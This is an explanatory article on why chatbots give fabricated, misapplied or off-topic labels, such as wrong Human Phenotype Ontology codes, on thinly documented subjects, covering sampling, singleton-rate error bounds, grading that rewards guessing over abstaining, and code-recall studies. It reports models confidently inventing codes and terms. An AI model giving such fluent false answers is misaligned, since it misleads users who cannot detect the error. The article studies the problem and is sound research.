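# Wrong category names in chatbot answers on thinly documented subjects

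## What a wrong label is and how a chatbot comes to write one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues. People ask them about specialist subjects, where answers contain many names, such as the subtype of a disease, the class of a mineral, or the code under which a hospital files a symptom. When few people have written about a subject, a chatbot can write fluently about it but get the names wrong, either by inventing a name or by using one that belongs to something else. Readers can't detect these errors from the writing alone. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn life scientists that a fabricated citation reads as fluently and confidently as an accurate one. There is no reason to expect a wrong type name or code to be easier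 to spot.

### Labels and the lists they come from

A label is a class name, type name, code or technical term that an answer assigns to something. Many labels come from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed, published list of permitted labels. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary that gives each term an identifier and connects the terms by relations such as "is a type of".

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is useful for studying wrong labels because anyone can look up its codes. Geneticists use it to record patients' signs and symptoms, especially in rare diseases. Each term has a name, often some synonyms, and a code consisting of "HP:" and seven digits. A term can have more than one parent. In an example from *PhenoDis*, a database of rare heart diseases, calcific mitral stenosis (HP:0200129) is a type of both mitral stenosis (HP:0001718) and mitral valve calcification (HP:0004382). *The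 Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all diagnostic software in clinical genetics now relies on the HPO. A wrong code can therefore misinform a reader, and it may also lead a program to compare the patient with the wrong diseases.

One request shows most of what can go wrong. "Vascular dilatation", the widening of a blood vessel, is an HPO term, but it is less familiar than diabetes or hypertension. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues report asking ChatGPT for the term's code in September 2023, when the chatbot ran on the now long-outdated GPT-3.5. ChatGPT did not recognise the term and suggested "Arterial dilation" instead, with the code HP:0012824. The HPO had no term of that name, and HP:0012824 is the code for "Severity".

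### Fabricated, misapplied and off-topic labels

A fabricated label exists in no source or classification scheme. "Arterial dilation" doesn't fit this definition perfectly, since doctors do use the phrase and only its standing as an HPO term is invented. An invented code is a clearer example. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (Groza, Caufield and colleagues, 2024) lists several codes that models produced and the ontology did not contain, including HP:0020115. However, Gargano and colleagues count 2,239 new HPO terms since their previous update, so a code that is fabricated in one year may belong to a real sign in the next.

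A misapplied label is a real label from the right scheme, given to the wrong thing. For example, HP:0012824 is misapplied when it is used to label a widened blood vessel. Someone who only checks whether the code exists will miss the error.

An off-topic label is a real label from another subject or another scheme. ChatGPT would have produced one if it had answered with a code from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Robinson, Mungall and Haendel (2015), in *Capturing phenotypes for precision medicine*, cite a comparison in which ICD-10 covered 9 per cent of the HPO's concepts and SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, covered 30 per cent. ICD-10 therefore had no equivalent for most signs, and a code from it would seldom be a harmless translation. Some off-topic labels are harmless, though. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose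 and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, had models assign codes for studies of drug safety and use. When a model gave a SNOMED CT code and the reference answer used the numbering of OMOP, a research database standard, the researchers recorded a difference of convention rather than an error.

Off-topic labels also occur where no codes are involved. Suppose someone asks about the types of catathrenia, a little-known condition in which people groan in their sleep. The chatbot replies that the types are stuporous, excited and malignant, and describes each. These are real terms, but they are forms of catatonia, a much better-known disturbance of movement and behaviour, which the reply never mentions. Graders have trouble with this kind of swap because each description may be true of catatonia.

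Researchers draw the lines between these errors in different places. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* reports incorrect codes separately from terms that the HPO website does not return, and *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) separates invented identifiers from other wrong ones. Definitions of "hallucination" also differ. In general use, the word means a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods and mention a common alternative definition, output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. All the wrong labels described above are hallucinations in the general sense, but Groza and colleagues count only non-existent codes, though they concede that the other false positives could be included. A paper that uses this narrower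 definition can report very few hallucinations even when a great many labels are misapplied.

Instead of giving a wrong label, a chatbot can abstain by answering "I don't know" or by saying that the thing does not seem to exist. Abstentions can also be mistaken, as when Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT insist that some real HPO terms did not exist. The form of a question can discourage abstention. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test built on invented terms, Jung and Gonen (2026) distinguish questions that leave existence open ("Does the term X actually exist?") from questions that assume it ("When was X first introduced?").

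### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection step picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

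*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) used a prompt that asks for the HPO code of a term and tells the model to return only the code, in the format HP:1234567. The reply is then almost certain to begin with "HP", a colon and digits. The first digits are also easy to predict, because so many HPO codes start with zeros. Only the later digits identify the term, and a bare model does not look them up in the ontology. If training has tied no particular digits to "vascular dilatation", the probability spreads over many candidates, and the selection step still picks one. The model predicts the next tokens from text that now includes that choice, so they complete it into a full seven-digit code.

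The prompt also does not allow "I don't know" as an answer, though allowing it does not always help. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, none of them in the right season.

Those dates differ because of sampling, the rule by which the program picks a token from the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the likeliest token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. Suppose the correct next group of digits has a probability of 3 per cent and thirty wrong groups share the rest. Always picking the likeliest group then gives the same wrong code every time, so lowering the temperature makes the answer more consistent but not correct. Picking at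 random in proportion to the probabilities gives varying wrong codes, and the right group about three times in a hundred.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those discarded. In the example with thirty-one groups of digits, keeping only the ten likeliest could remove the right one.

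### What training contributes

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text has no labels for true and false; the model receives only examples of fluent language. Badhe and colleagues point out that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to its share of the training text, so a common fact repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction, while later text can overwrite what the model learned from a rare one.

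Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it, often with human ratings, to follow instructions and give useful replies. This later training could also teach the model to abstain, but how far it does so is disputed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that later training reduces hallucination but argue that the usual tests work against that reduction. These tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Badhe and colleagues describe an opposite pressure, in which training for safety and helpfulness leads models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, including some they might have answered correctly. The two pressures can coexist, and their balance probably differs between models.

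### Why the name comes easily and the link does not

Technical names are built from a fairly small set of parts, which a program can recombine without any information about the subject. Jung and Gonen deliberately invented terms this way. Their software cut "enteric" and "macromolecule" into pieces, joined two of the pieces into "entermolecule", and used it to replace "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". Two fluent English speakers rated the plausibility of such invented terms, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for rare real terms. A language model has learned far subtler patterns, so it should be able to produce plausible terms easily. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and received three wrong answers. Two of them, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", matched the four letters exactly.

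Codes are even easier to invent. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* describes models that produced codes resembling valid dental ones but absent from the official list, and attributes this to the models extending letter-and-number patterns. Developers can force an output into a set form, but Sharpton and colleagues note that this doesn't ensure the content is true.

Some names give no clue to what they refer to. HP:0001250 is the code for seizure, and HP:0001251 is the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, call such identifiers arbitrary and contrast them with gene symbols like TP53, which abbreviates "tumor protein p53". A model that has learned how gene symbols abbreviate protein names has some chance with a symbol it has rarely seen, but it has to memorise the meaning of each arbitrary code separately.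 OpenAI makes the same point with the example of software that can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs but can't work out a pet's birthday, however many photographs it is trained on.

Most category names fall between these extremes. They partly describe their object, so a chatbot that guesses a name from the pattern will sometimes be right. But the guessed name can describe the object well even if no specialist has adopted it, and the chatbot has then fabricated a label that looks better than many real ones.

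A model can therefore handle a concept and still get its label wrong. Pericharla and colleagues observe that medical papers often use a term without its code. A model's training data may contain thousands of passages about tremor but hardly any that pair the word with its code, HP:0001337.

### Few sources, rare sources and inconsistent names

A subject is thinly covered if it appears rarely in the text on which developers trained a model. The many subjects like this are called the long tail, in contrast to the few that texts mention often. Badhe and colleagues note that there is no agreed frequency at which the tail begins. The training data of most commercial models is also secret, so researchers estimate frequency from public collections.

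Users who get a bad answer on an obscure topic tend to conclude that nothing is known about it. Sometimes they are right. A condition described in only two case reports, or a classification that one author proposed in a single article, has few sources for anyone to find.

In other cases sources exist, but the training data contains few of them. Badhe and colleagues mention languages with little text online, historical records that archives digitised late or unevenly, and events after the training data's cutoff date. The HPO codes are another example because the complete list is public, but most prose about the signs leaves the codes out. In such cases a chatbot that searches the web may find what the model lacks, if it reads the page correctly.

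Inconsistent naming produces similar failures for a different reason. The HPO term "Hearing impairment" (HP:0000365) has synonyms including "Deafness", "Hypoacusis" and "Hearing loss", and Wang and colleagues add that a doctor may write that a patient has difficulty hearing. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations*, an overview of a contest for software that assigns HPO terms, lists as a frequent source of error clinicians' free descriptions, which often share no word with the official term. Plenty of text may exist on such a subject, but under different names that neither a search nor a model reliably connects. Counting only the text that uses one of those names will make the subject seem obscure.

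The same confusion can affect research. Jung and Gonen treat a term as non-existent if it never occurs in a collection of more than three billion documents. They defend this as a reasonable stand-in, and it surely is for most of their invented terms, but it would also classify a real term as non-existent if that term survives only in print or under another spelling.

### Where the evidence comes from

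Few studies examine labels alone. Hier and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first systematic study of why language models fail to link terms to identifiers. Most of the evidence comes from research with wider aims. Some researchers derive error rates mathematically from assumptions about how often facts occur in training. Others compare a model's errors with how often the facts appear in large text collections, or test models on codes and categories that can be checked against a published list. Still others ask models about invented terms, alter the training data, inspect a model's internal workings, or observe chatbots in ordinary use. A separate group of studies measures how well automatic detectors identify false statements.

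Much of this research uses medical codes because a computer can grade the answers. Type names in a small branch of musicology or soil science have no such answer key, so applying the findings to them relies on inference from the mechanism. That inference is weaker for descriptive names than for arbitrary ones like HP:0001251.

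## Mathematical arguments for why rarely stated facts produce errors

A language model trained only on true statements can still write false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved this for an idealised model that writes statements without a prompt and never abstains. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Both papers derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models that depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

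### Judging statements and writing them

The 2025 proof starts with a program that has to classify statements such as "The HPO code for tremor is HP:0001337" as valid or invalid, a task that is easier than writing. Half of the test statements are true, and each appears in proportion to its frequency in the training text. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely to appear.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. Call the set of plausible errors E and the set of valid statements V, and write |E| and |V| for their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

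error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, a term explained below.

When the classifier wrongly accepts a false statement, that statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

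It can also go wrong by rejecting true statements to which the model gives low probabilities. If such statements make up 30 per cent of the training text, a model that imitates the text well will also devote about 30 per cent of its output to low-probability statements. Only |V| statements are true, and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 30 per cent consists of errors.

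This last step assumes calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. The proof needs only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ, the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold of 1/|E| and the share of the model's output that does. A small δ doesn't require any knowledge, since a program that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

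Pretraining should make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

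### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Classifying is easy where a pattern exists, as in spelling, and hard where none does. The theorem about rare facts covers the hard case, in which each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of candidates and independently of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays and HPO codes come close to this.

If the training text never gives the answer to a question, nothing in training can depend on that answer, so we can treat it as picked at random after training ends. The classifier will then be wrong on such questions half the time on average, whatever it accepts or rejects. The inequality above doubles this error, so the writing error rate is roughly equal to the share of questions whose answers the training text never gave.

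Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone reads 1,000 randomly drawn statements that each pair a sign with a code, and 150 of the pairs appear only once. The next statement is drawn the same way, so the chance that its pair appears in none of the others, and is therefore new to the reader, is also about 15 per cent.

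Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples, including repetitions. If ten statements contain one fact six times, another twice, and two others once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent, although half of the four different facts are singletons. The paper gives the example that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The first 20 per cent is a share of all the training examples, but it is easy to misread as a share of the different facts.

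In the theorem, once-stated facts only indicate how much the training text leaves out. The theorem does not imply that a model will get those facts wrong. To show that the minimum error rate is nearly achievable, Kalai and colleagues construct an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once, and makes errors only on the rest. Only measurements can show whether real models retain a fact after one mention.

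### The bound with numbers

With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" takes the smallest such number over all questions. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample. Its 35 is 6 ln 300 rounded up, where the 300 comes from choosing 99 per cent confidence.

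Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound works out as follows for a very large training set and a small one.

| Percentage points | N = 1 billion | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.50 | 121.77 |
| Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | 18.95 | −102.32 |

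The corrections hardly matter in the large set, but in the small set they push the minimum error rate below zero, so it gives no information. Even if every fact were a singleton, the set would need about 8,000 examples for the minimum to rise above zero. At a singleton rate of 20 per cent, it would need about 330,000.

The companion result gives an upper limit for the algorithm that memorises what it has seen:

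error rate ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The upper limit is just under 20 per cent for a billion examples, which is close to the lower limit. For 5,000 examples, the upper limit is 38 per cent and there is no useful lower limit.

With few examples, the proof's allowance for unlucky samples is larger than the quantity it corrects, so the minimum can be negative even when errors are common. Turing's estimate is much more reliable. Kalai and colleagues quote an older guarantee that the share of singletons among 5,000 examples is within 8.4 percentage points of the unseen share, again with 99 per cent probability.

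### Applying the bound to one small field

A specialist subject may have only a few hundred statements in the training data, too few for the formula to give a minimum error rate for that subject alone. Pooling thousands of subjects makes N large enough, but the result is an average over all the questions, weighted by how often each comes up. An average error rate of 19 per cent is compatible with 2 per cent in one subject and 90 per cent in another. The theorem is a reason to expect errors wherever the training text has gaps, but nobody can use it to calculate how often a chatbot will get the types of catathrenia wrong.

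The correction also depends on the number of possible labels. It is 0.02 percentage points for a list of 10,000 codes, where each question has 9,999 wrong answers, but 67 points for a classification with four types, where each question has three. Because the formula uses the smallest number of wrong answers for any question in the set, a single yes-or-no question would make the bound useless for all the others.

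Descriptive names also violate the assumption that right answers are random, so a model may do better than the bound when naming types it has never seen.

Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. A trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back to affect it. If the two versions are equally common, the model chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

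Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar weakness to explain invented references: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Few publications should be singletons, since they appear on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, yet chatbots are notorious for making them up. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and the singleton rate would not have predicted the problem. Published code lists may well be another such case, since copies are easy to find and models still get the codes wrong.

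### Experiments that vary the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model learned from 10,000 such statements and then generated another 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

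A slope of one half is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns warn that the slope varies considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. They therefore use the theory to predict the direction of the effect, not exact error rates.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent, and models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster. But every training set had 10,000 examples, so sets with fewer singletons also described fewer people. Models trained on those sets had less to learn as well as more repetition, and the experiment can't separate the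 two effects.

Miao and Kearns also made models overconfident about some facts by repeating them. In the bigram models, counting about 6 per cent of the statements one extra time halved hallucination in some cases, with the singleton rate held fixed. With the smaller T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. Both GPT-2 models hallucinated more after late repetition, but 8 to 10 per cent less after early repetition. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to them.

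These percentages also come from biographies that the models wrote freely. The researchers also measured errors in prompted recall, where a model completes a sentence such as "[Name]'s birthday is". In the smaller T5 model, late repetition left those errors roughly unchanged. A user who asks for the name of a disease subtype relies on prompted recall, so repetition might do little to reduce wrong labels.

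### Giving up calibration

The repetition experiments point to the main objection to the bound, which is that it subtracts δ in full. It therefore sets no minimum error rate for a model with a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a δ of 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues accept this and describe a program that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is badly calibrated, since human text contains far more than stock answers and abstentions. OpenAI accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in its summary of the work, and Kalai and colleagues' reason is that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

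Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent these errors. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in such text, and it guesses where an answer would usually appear but was missing from its training data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating simply by being miscalibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The argument assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that the training data does not indicate which unseen statements are true, so a new statement is almost certain to be false.

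Das and Srivastava also repair a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's work, where one version of the bound gets weaker as the training set grows. If unseen statements outnumber possible facts by a million to one, that bound becomes uninformative at about a million training statements. Kalai and Vempala avoided this with an extra assumption about probabilities, which Das and Srivastava do not need. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. However, their setting has no user questions, and it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out learning from patterns, which is a strong assumption for category names that are partly descriptive.

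### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The second half of the 2025 argument concerns test scoring that favours guessing over abstaining. Whether a guess scores better depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a model is 20 per cent confident in a label. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, a guess earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better.

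In general, an error penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t.

| Points lost for an error | Confidence above which a guess pays | Average score of a guess at 20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.)

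Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Grading by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes more than three times as many errors as another. Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. The second, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2 per cent. When the instructions stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5 per cent of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent and its error rate to 76.7 per cent, which suggests that only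 about one in ten of the answers it had withheld would have been right.

The same paper tests a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who chose models by accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. When the question stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, a version of the remedy improved the scores at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

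Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding the penalties for wrong answers to the questions in existing tests. They concede that real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be. They show that common scores count against a cautious model, but not how much those scores have influenced the training of any particular chatbot. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

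### Which wrong label appears

Neither half of the argument predicts which wrong answer a model will give. The proof counts errors without ranking them by severity, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An answer with several claims counts as one error whether one of them is false or all are. A reply that invents a name for one type of catathrenia therefore counts the same as one that describes catatonia throughout.

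The algorithm used to prove the upper limit picks at random among all the candidates when it has not seen the answer. If chatbots did the same, names from a better-known subject would appear no more often than any others. They do appear more often, and explaining why requires studying what models learn about related words, which researchers do by changing the training data or examining a model's internal workings.

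## Studies that compare errors with how much has been written

One way to study thin coverage is to count how often a fact appears in text, ask a model about it, and see whether accuracy rises with the count. Two 2023 papers established this method. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues) counted relevant documents in training collections, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues) used Wikipedia page views. Both found lower accuracy on rarer facts, which researchers usually took to mean that the models had never stored those facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) disputes that reading, arguing that large models store most rare facts but often fail to produce them.

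### Codes for 23,000 medical and biological terms

Medical codes suit this method because each has one exact spelling that a computer can search for. Hier and colleagues used 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a controlled vocabulary that describes what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. The GO terms they chose all name parts of the cell, such as the nucleus (GO:0005634). They gave each official name to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and asked for the code. They also searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, for every name and every code.

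| | HPO | GO (parts of the cell) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| Correct codes, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Correct codes, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Average number of articles containing the name | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average number of articles containing the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |

HPO names appear in almost eight times as many articles as GO names, but HPO codes appear in only a ninth as many articles as GO codes. Accuracy tracked the number of articles containing the codes rather than the number containing the names.

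Hier and colleagues then tested nine possible predictors of a right answer. Two were the article counts for the term's name and for its code. Two more were how many times curators had used the term in annotation and whether they had used it at all. In annotation, curators record that a disease has a certain sign or that a protein occurs in a certain part of the cell. The other five were the length of the name, whether the digits of the code begin with 000, how varied the characters of the code are, how deep the term lies in the hierarchy, and whether it has any subtypes.

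A logistic regression, which combines such measures into an estimated probability of success, gave the most weight to the annotation measures, the article count for the code and, in the HPO only, the leading zeros. Length and depth mattered little. When comparing a randomly chosen correctly coded HPO term with a wrongly coded one, the regression ranked the correct one higher about 94 or 95 times in 100, depending on the language model. But it identified only 39 per cent of the terms that Llama coded correctly and 48 per cent of those that GPT-4o did. Its overall accuracy was 93 to 95 per cent, but predicting failure for every HPO term would have been right about 91 per cent of the time.

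### Terms that nobody uses

Curators had never used 40.4 per cent of the HPO terms to describe a disease, or 54.4 per cent of the GO terms to describe a protein. Hier and colleagues call these regions "ontology deserts". The models gave the right code for 0.3 per cent of the HPO terms and 0.4 per cent of the GO terms in these deserts.

The accuracy on terms in use follows from these figures:

accuracy on used terms = (overall accuracy − share unused × accuracy on unused terms) / share used

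For the HPO, this gives (9.3 − 0.404 × 0.3) / 0.596, or 15.4 per cent, for Llama and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. The same calculation for GO gives 36 and 39 per cent.

The models failed on about 85 per cent of the HPO terms that curators use. Because most HPO terms are in use, these failures account for about 56 per cent of all the wrong HPO codes. The models almost always failed on terms that curators do not use, but a model that did as well on those as on the used terms would still get only about 15 per cent of HPO terms right.

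Hier and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their figures do not separate fabricated codes from misapplied ones.

### The leading zeros

About 34 per cent of HPO codes have digits that begin with 000. The models did better on these codes, even after the regression controlled for the other eight measures. Hier and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split these codes into regular pieces. The prefix also leaves four digits to recall instead of seven.

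However, GO codes also have seven digits, and the effect was negligible for them, which an explanation based on digits alone does not predict. The age of the terms may contribute. If HPO curators assigned numbers roughly in order, the low numbers belong to older terms, whose codes have had longer to spread through websites and databases that a PubMed Central search misses.

### Four kinds of identifier

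In an earlier study by the same group, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) compared codes with more familiar identifiers. They asked GPT-4 for HPO codes, GO codes and two identifiers for human proteins: the accession number, an arbitrary code in the protein database UniProtKB, and the gene symbol, which abbreviates the protein's name.

| Identifier requested | Terms | Average articles with the name | Average articles with the identifier | Correct |
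|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 18,800 | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| GO code | 1,839 | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
| UniProtKB accession number | 3,979 | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 3,974 | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

(One table in the paper prints accuracies of 67 and 53 per cent for GO codes and accession numbers. Those are close to the error rates that its own counts of correct answers imply.)

Across the four kinds, accuracy rises with the number of articles that contain the identifier but has no clear relation to the number that contain the name. The same holds within each of the three arbitrary kinds. A term's accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.33 with its identifier count and 0.03 to 0.14 with its name count. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, though a linear measure works poorly on counts this uneven.

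The counts leave much of GPT-4's performance on HPO terms unexplained. Do and colleagues used them to pick out 462 terms on which GPT-4 was more likely to be right than wrong, and it was right on 57 per cent of these. It was right on only 7 per cent of the other 18,338, but that group is so large that it supplied more than four-fifths of all the correct answers. GPT-4 must have learned many of those codes from text outside PubMed Central, or from very few appearances.

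The choice of terms also affects the overall score, and testing only terms already in use can roughly double it. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on 1,839 GO terms, while GPT-4o, a later model, scored 17.8 per cent on 4,023. About 1,835 of those 4,023 terms had been in use, almost exactly the size of the earlier sample. The earlier sample therefore probably left out unused terms, and its 33 per cent is close to the 39 per cent calculated above for GPT-4o on used terms.

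### Why gene symbols are easier

Among gene symbols, the count made no difference. Do and colleagues explain this by "lexicalization", meaning that the symbols have become something like words. The explanation is reasonable, but the data would look much the same without lexicalization. GPT-4 was right 95 per cent of the time, which leaves few errors to correlate with the count. Even the rarest symbols in the sample appeared in more than 100 articles on average, and hardly any HPO code appears in that many. The gene symbols were more meaningful and far more common than the HPO codes, so comparing the two does not show how much each property contributed.

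Pericharla and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing equal numbers of terms from twenty frequency bands of each vocabulary. They tested three models in both directions, from name to identifier and from identifier to name, and then fine-tuned the smallest.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO name to code | 0.4% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| HPO code to name | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
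| GO name to code | 2.4% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| GO code to name | 0.5% | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 73.7% | 88.9% | 95.3% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 22.8% | 51.6% | 59.7% |

The smallest model got nearly three-quarters of the gene symbols right but almost none of the GO codes. Accuracy on GO codes rose about fifteenfold from that model to GPT-4o, so a count of articles predicts accuracy only for a given model.

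Every model also did worse when it had to give the name for a code than when it had to give the code for a name. Authors tend to write the name first and put the code in brackets after it, so a model trained to predict the next token gets more practice at going from name to code. A user who pasted an HPO code into GPT-4o and asked what it meant would have got the correct name for about one code in 500.

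### Current models with the list in front of them

All these models are old, and current ones very probably recall more codes. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a search program finds candidate HPO terms for a phrase and a language model ranks them by name, synonyms and definition. The system chose the right term for 88.6 per cent of 2,100 phrases with Claude Opus 5 and for 87.7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure recall, because the system consults the HPO's list of terms.

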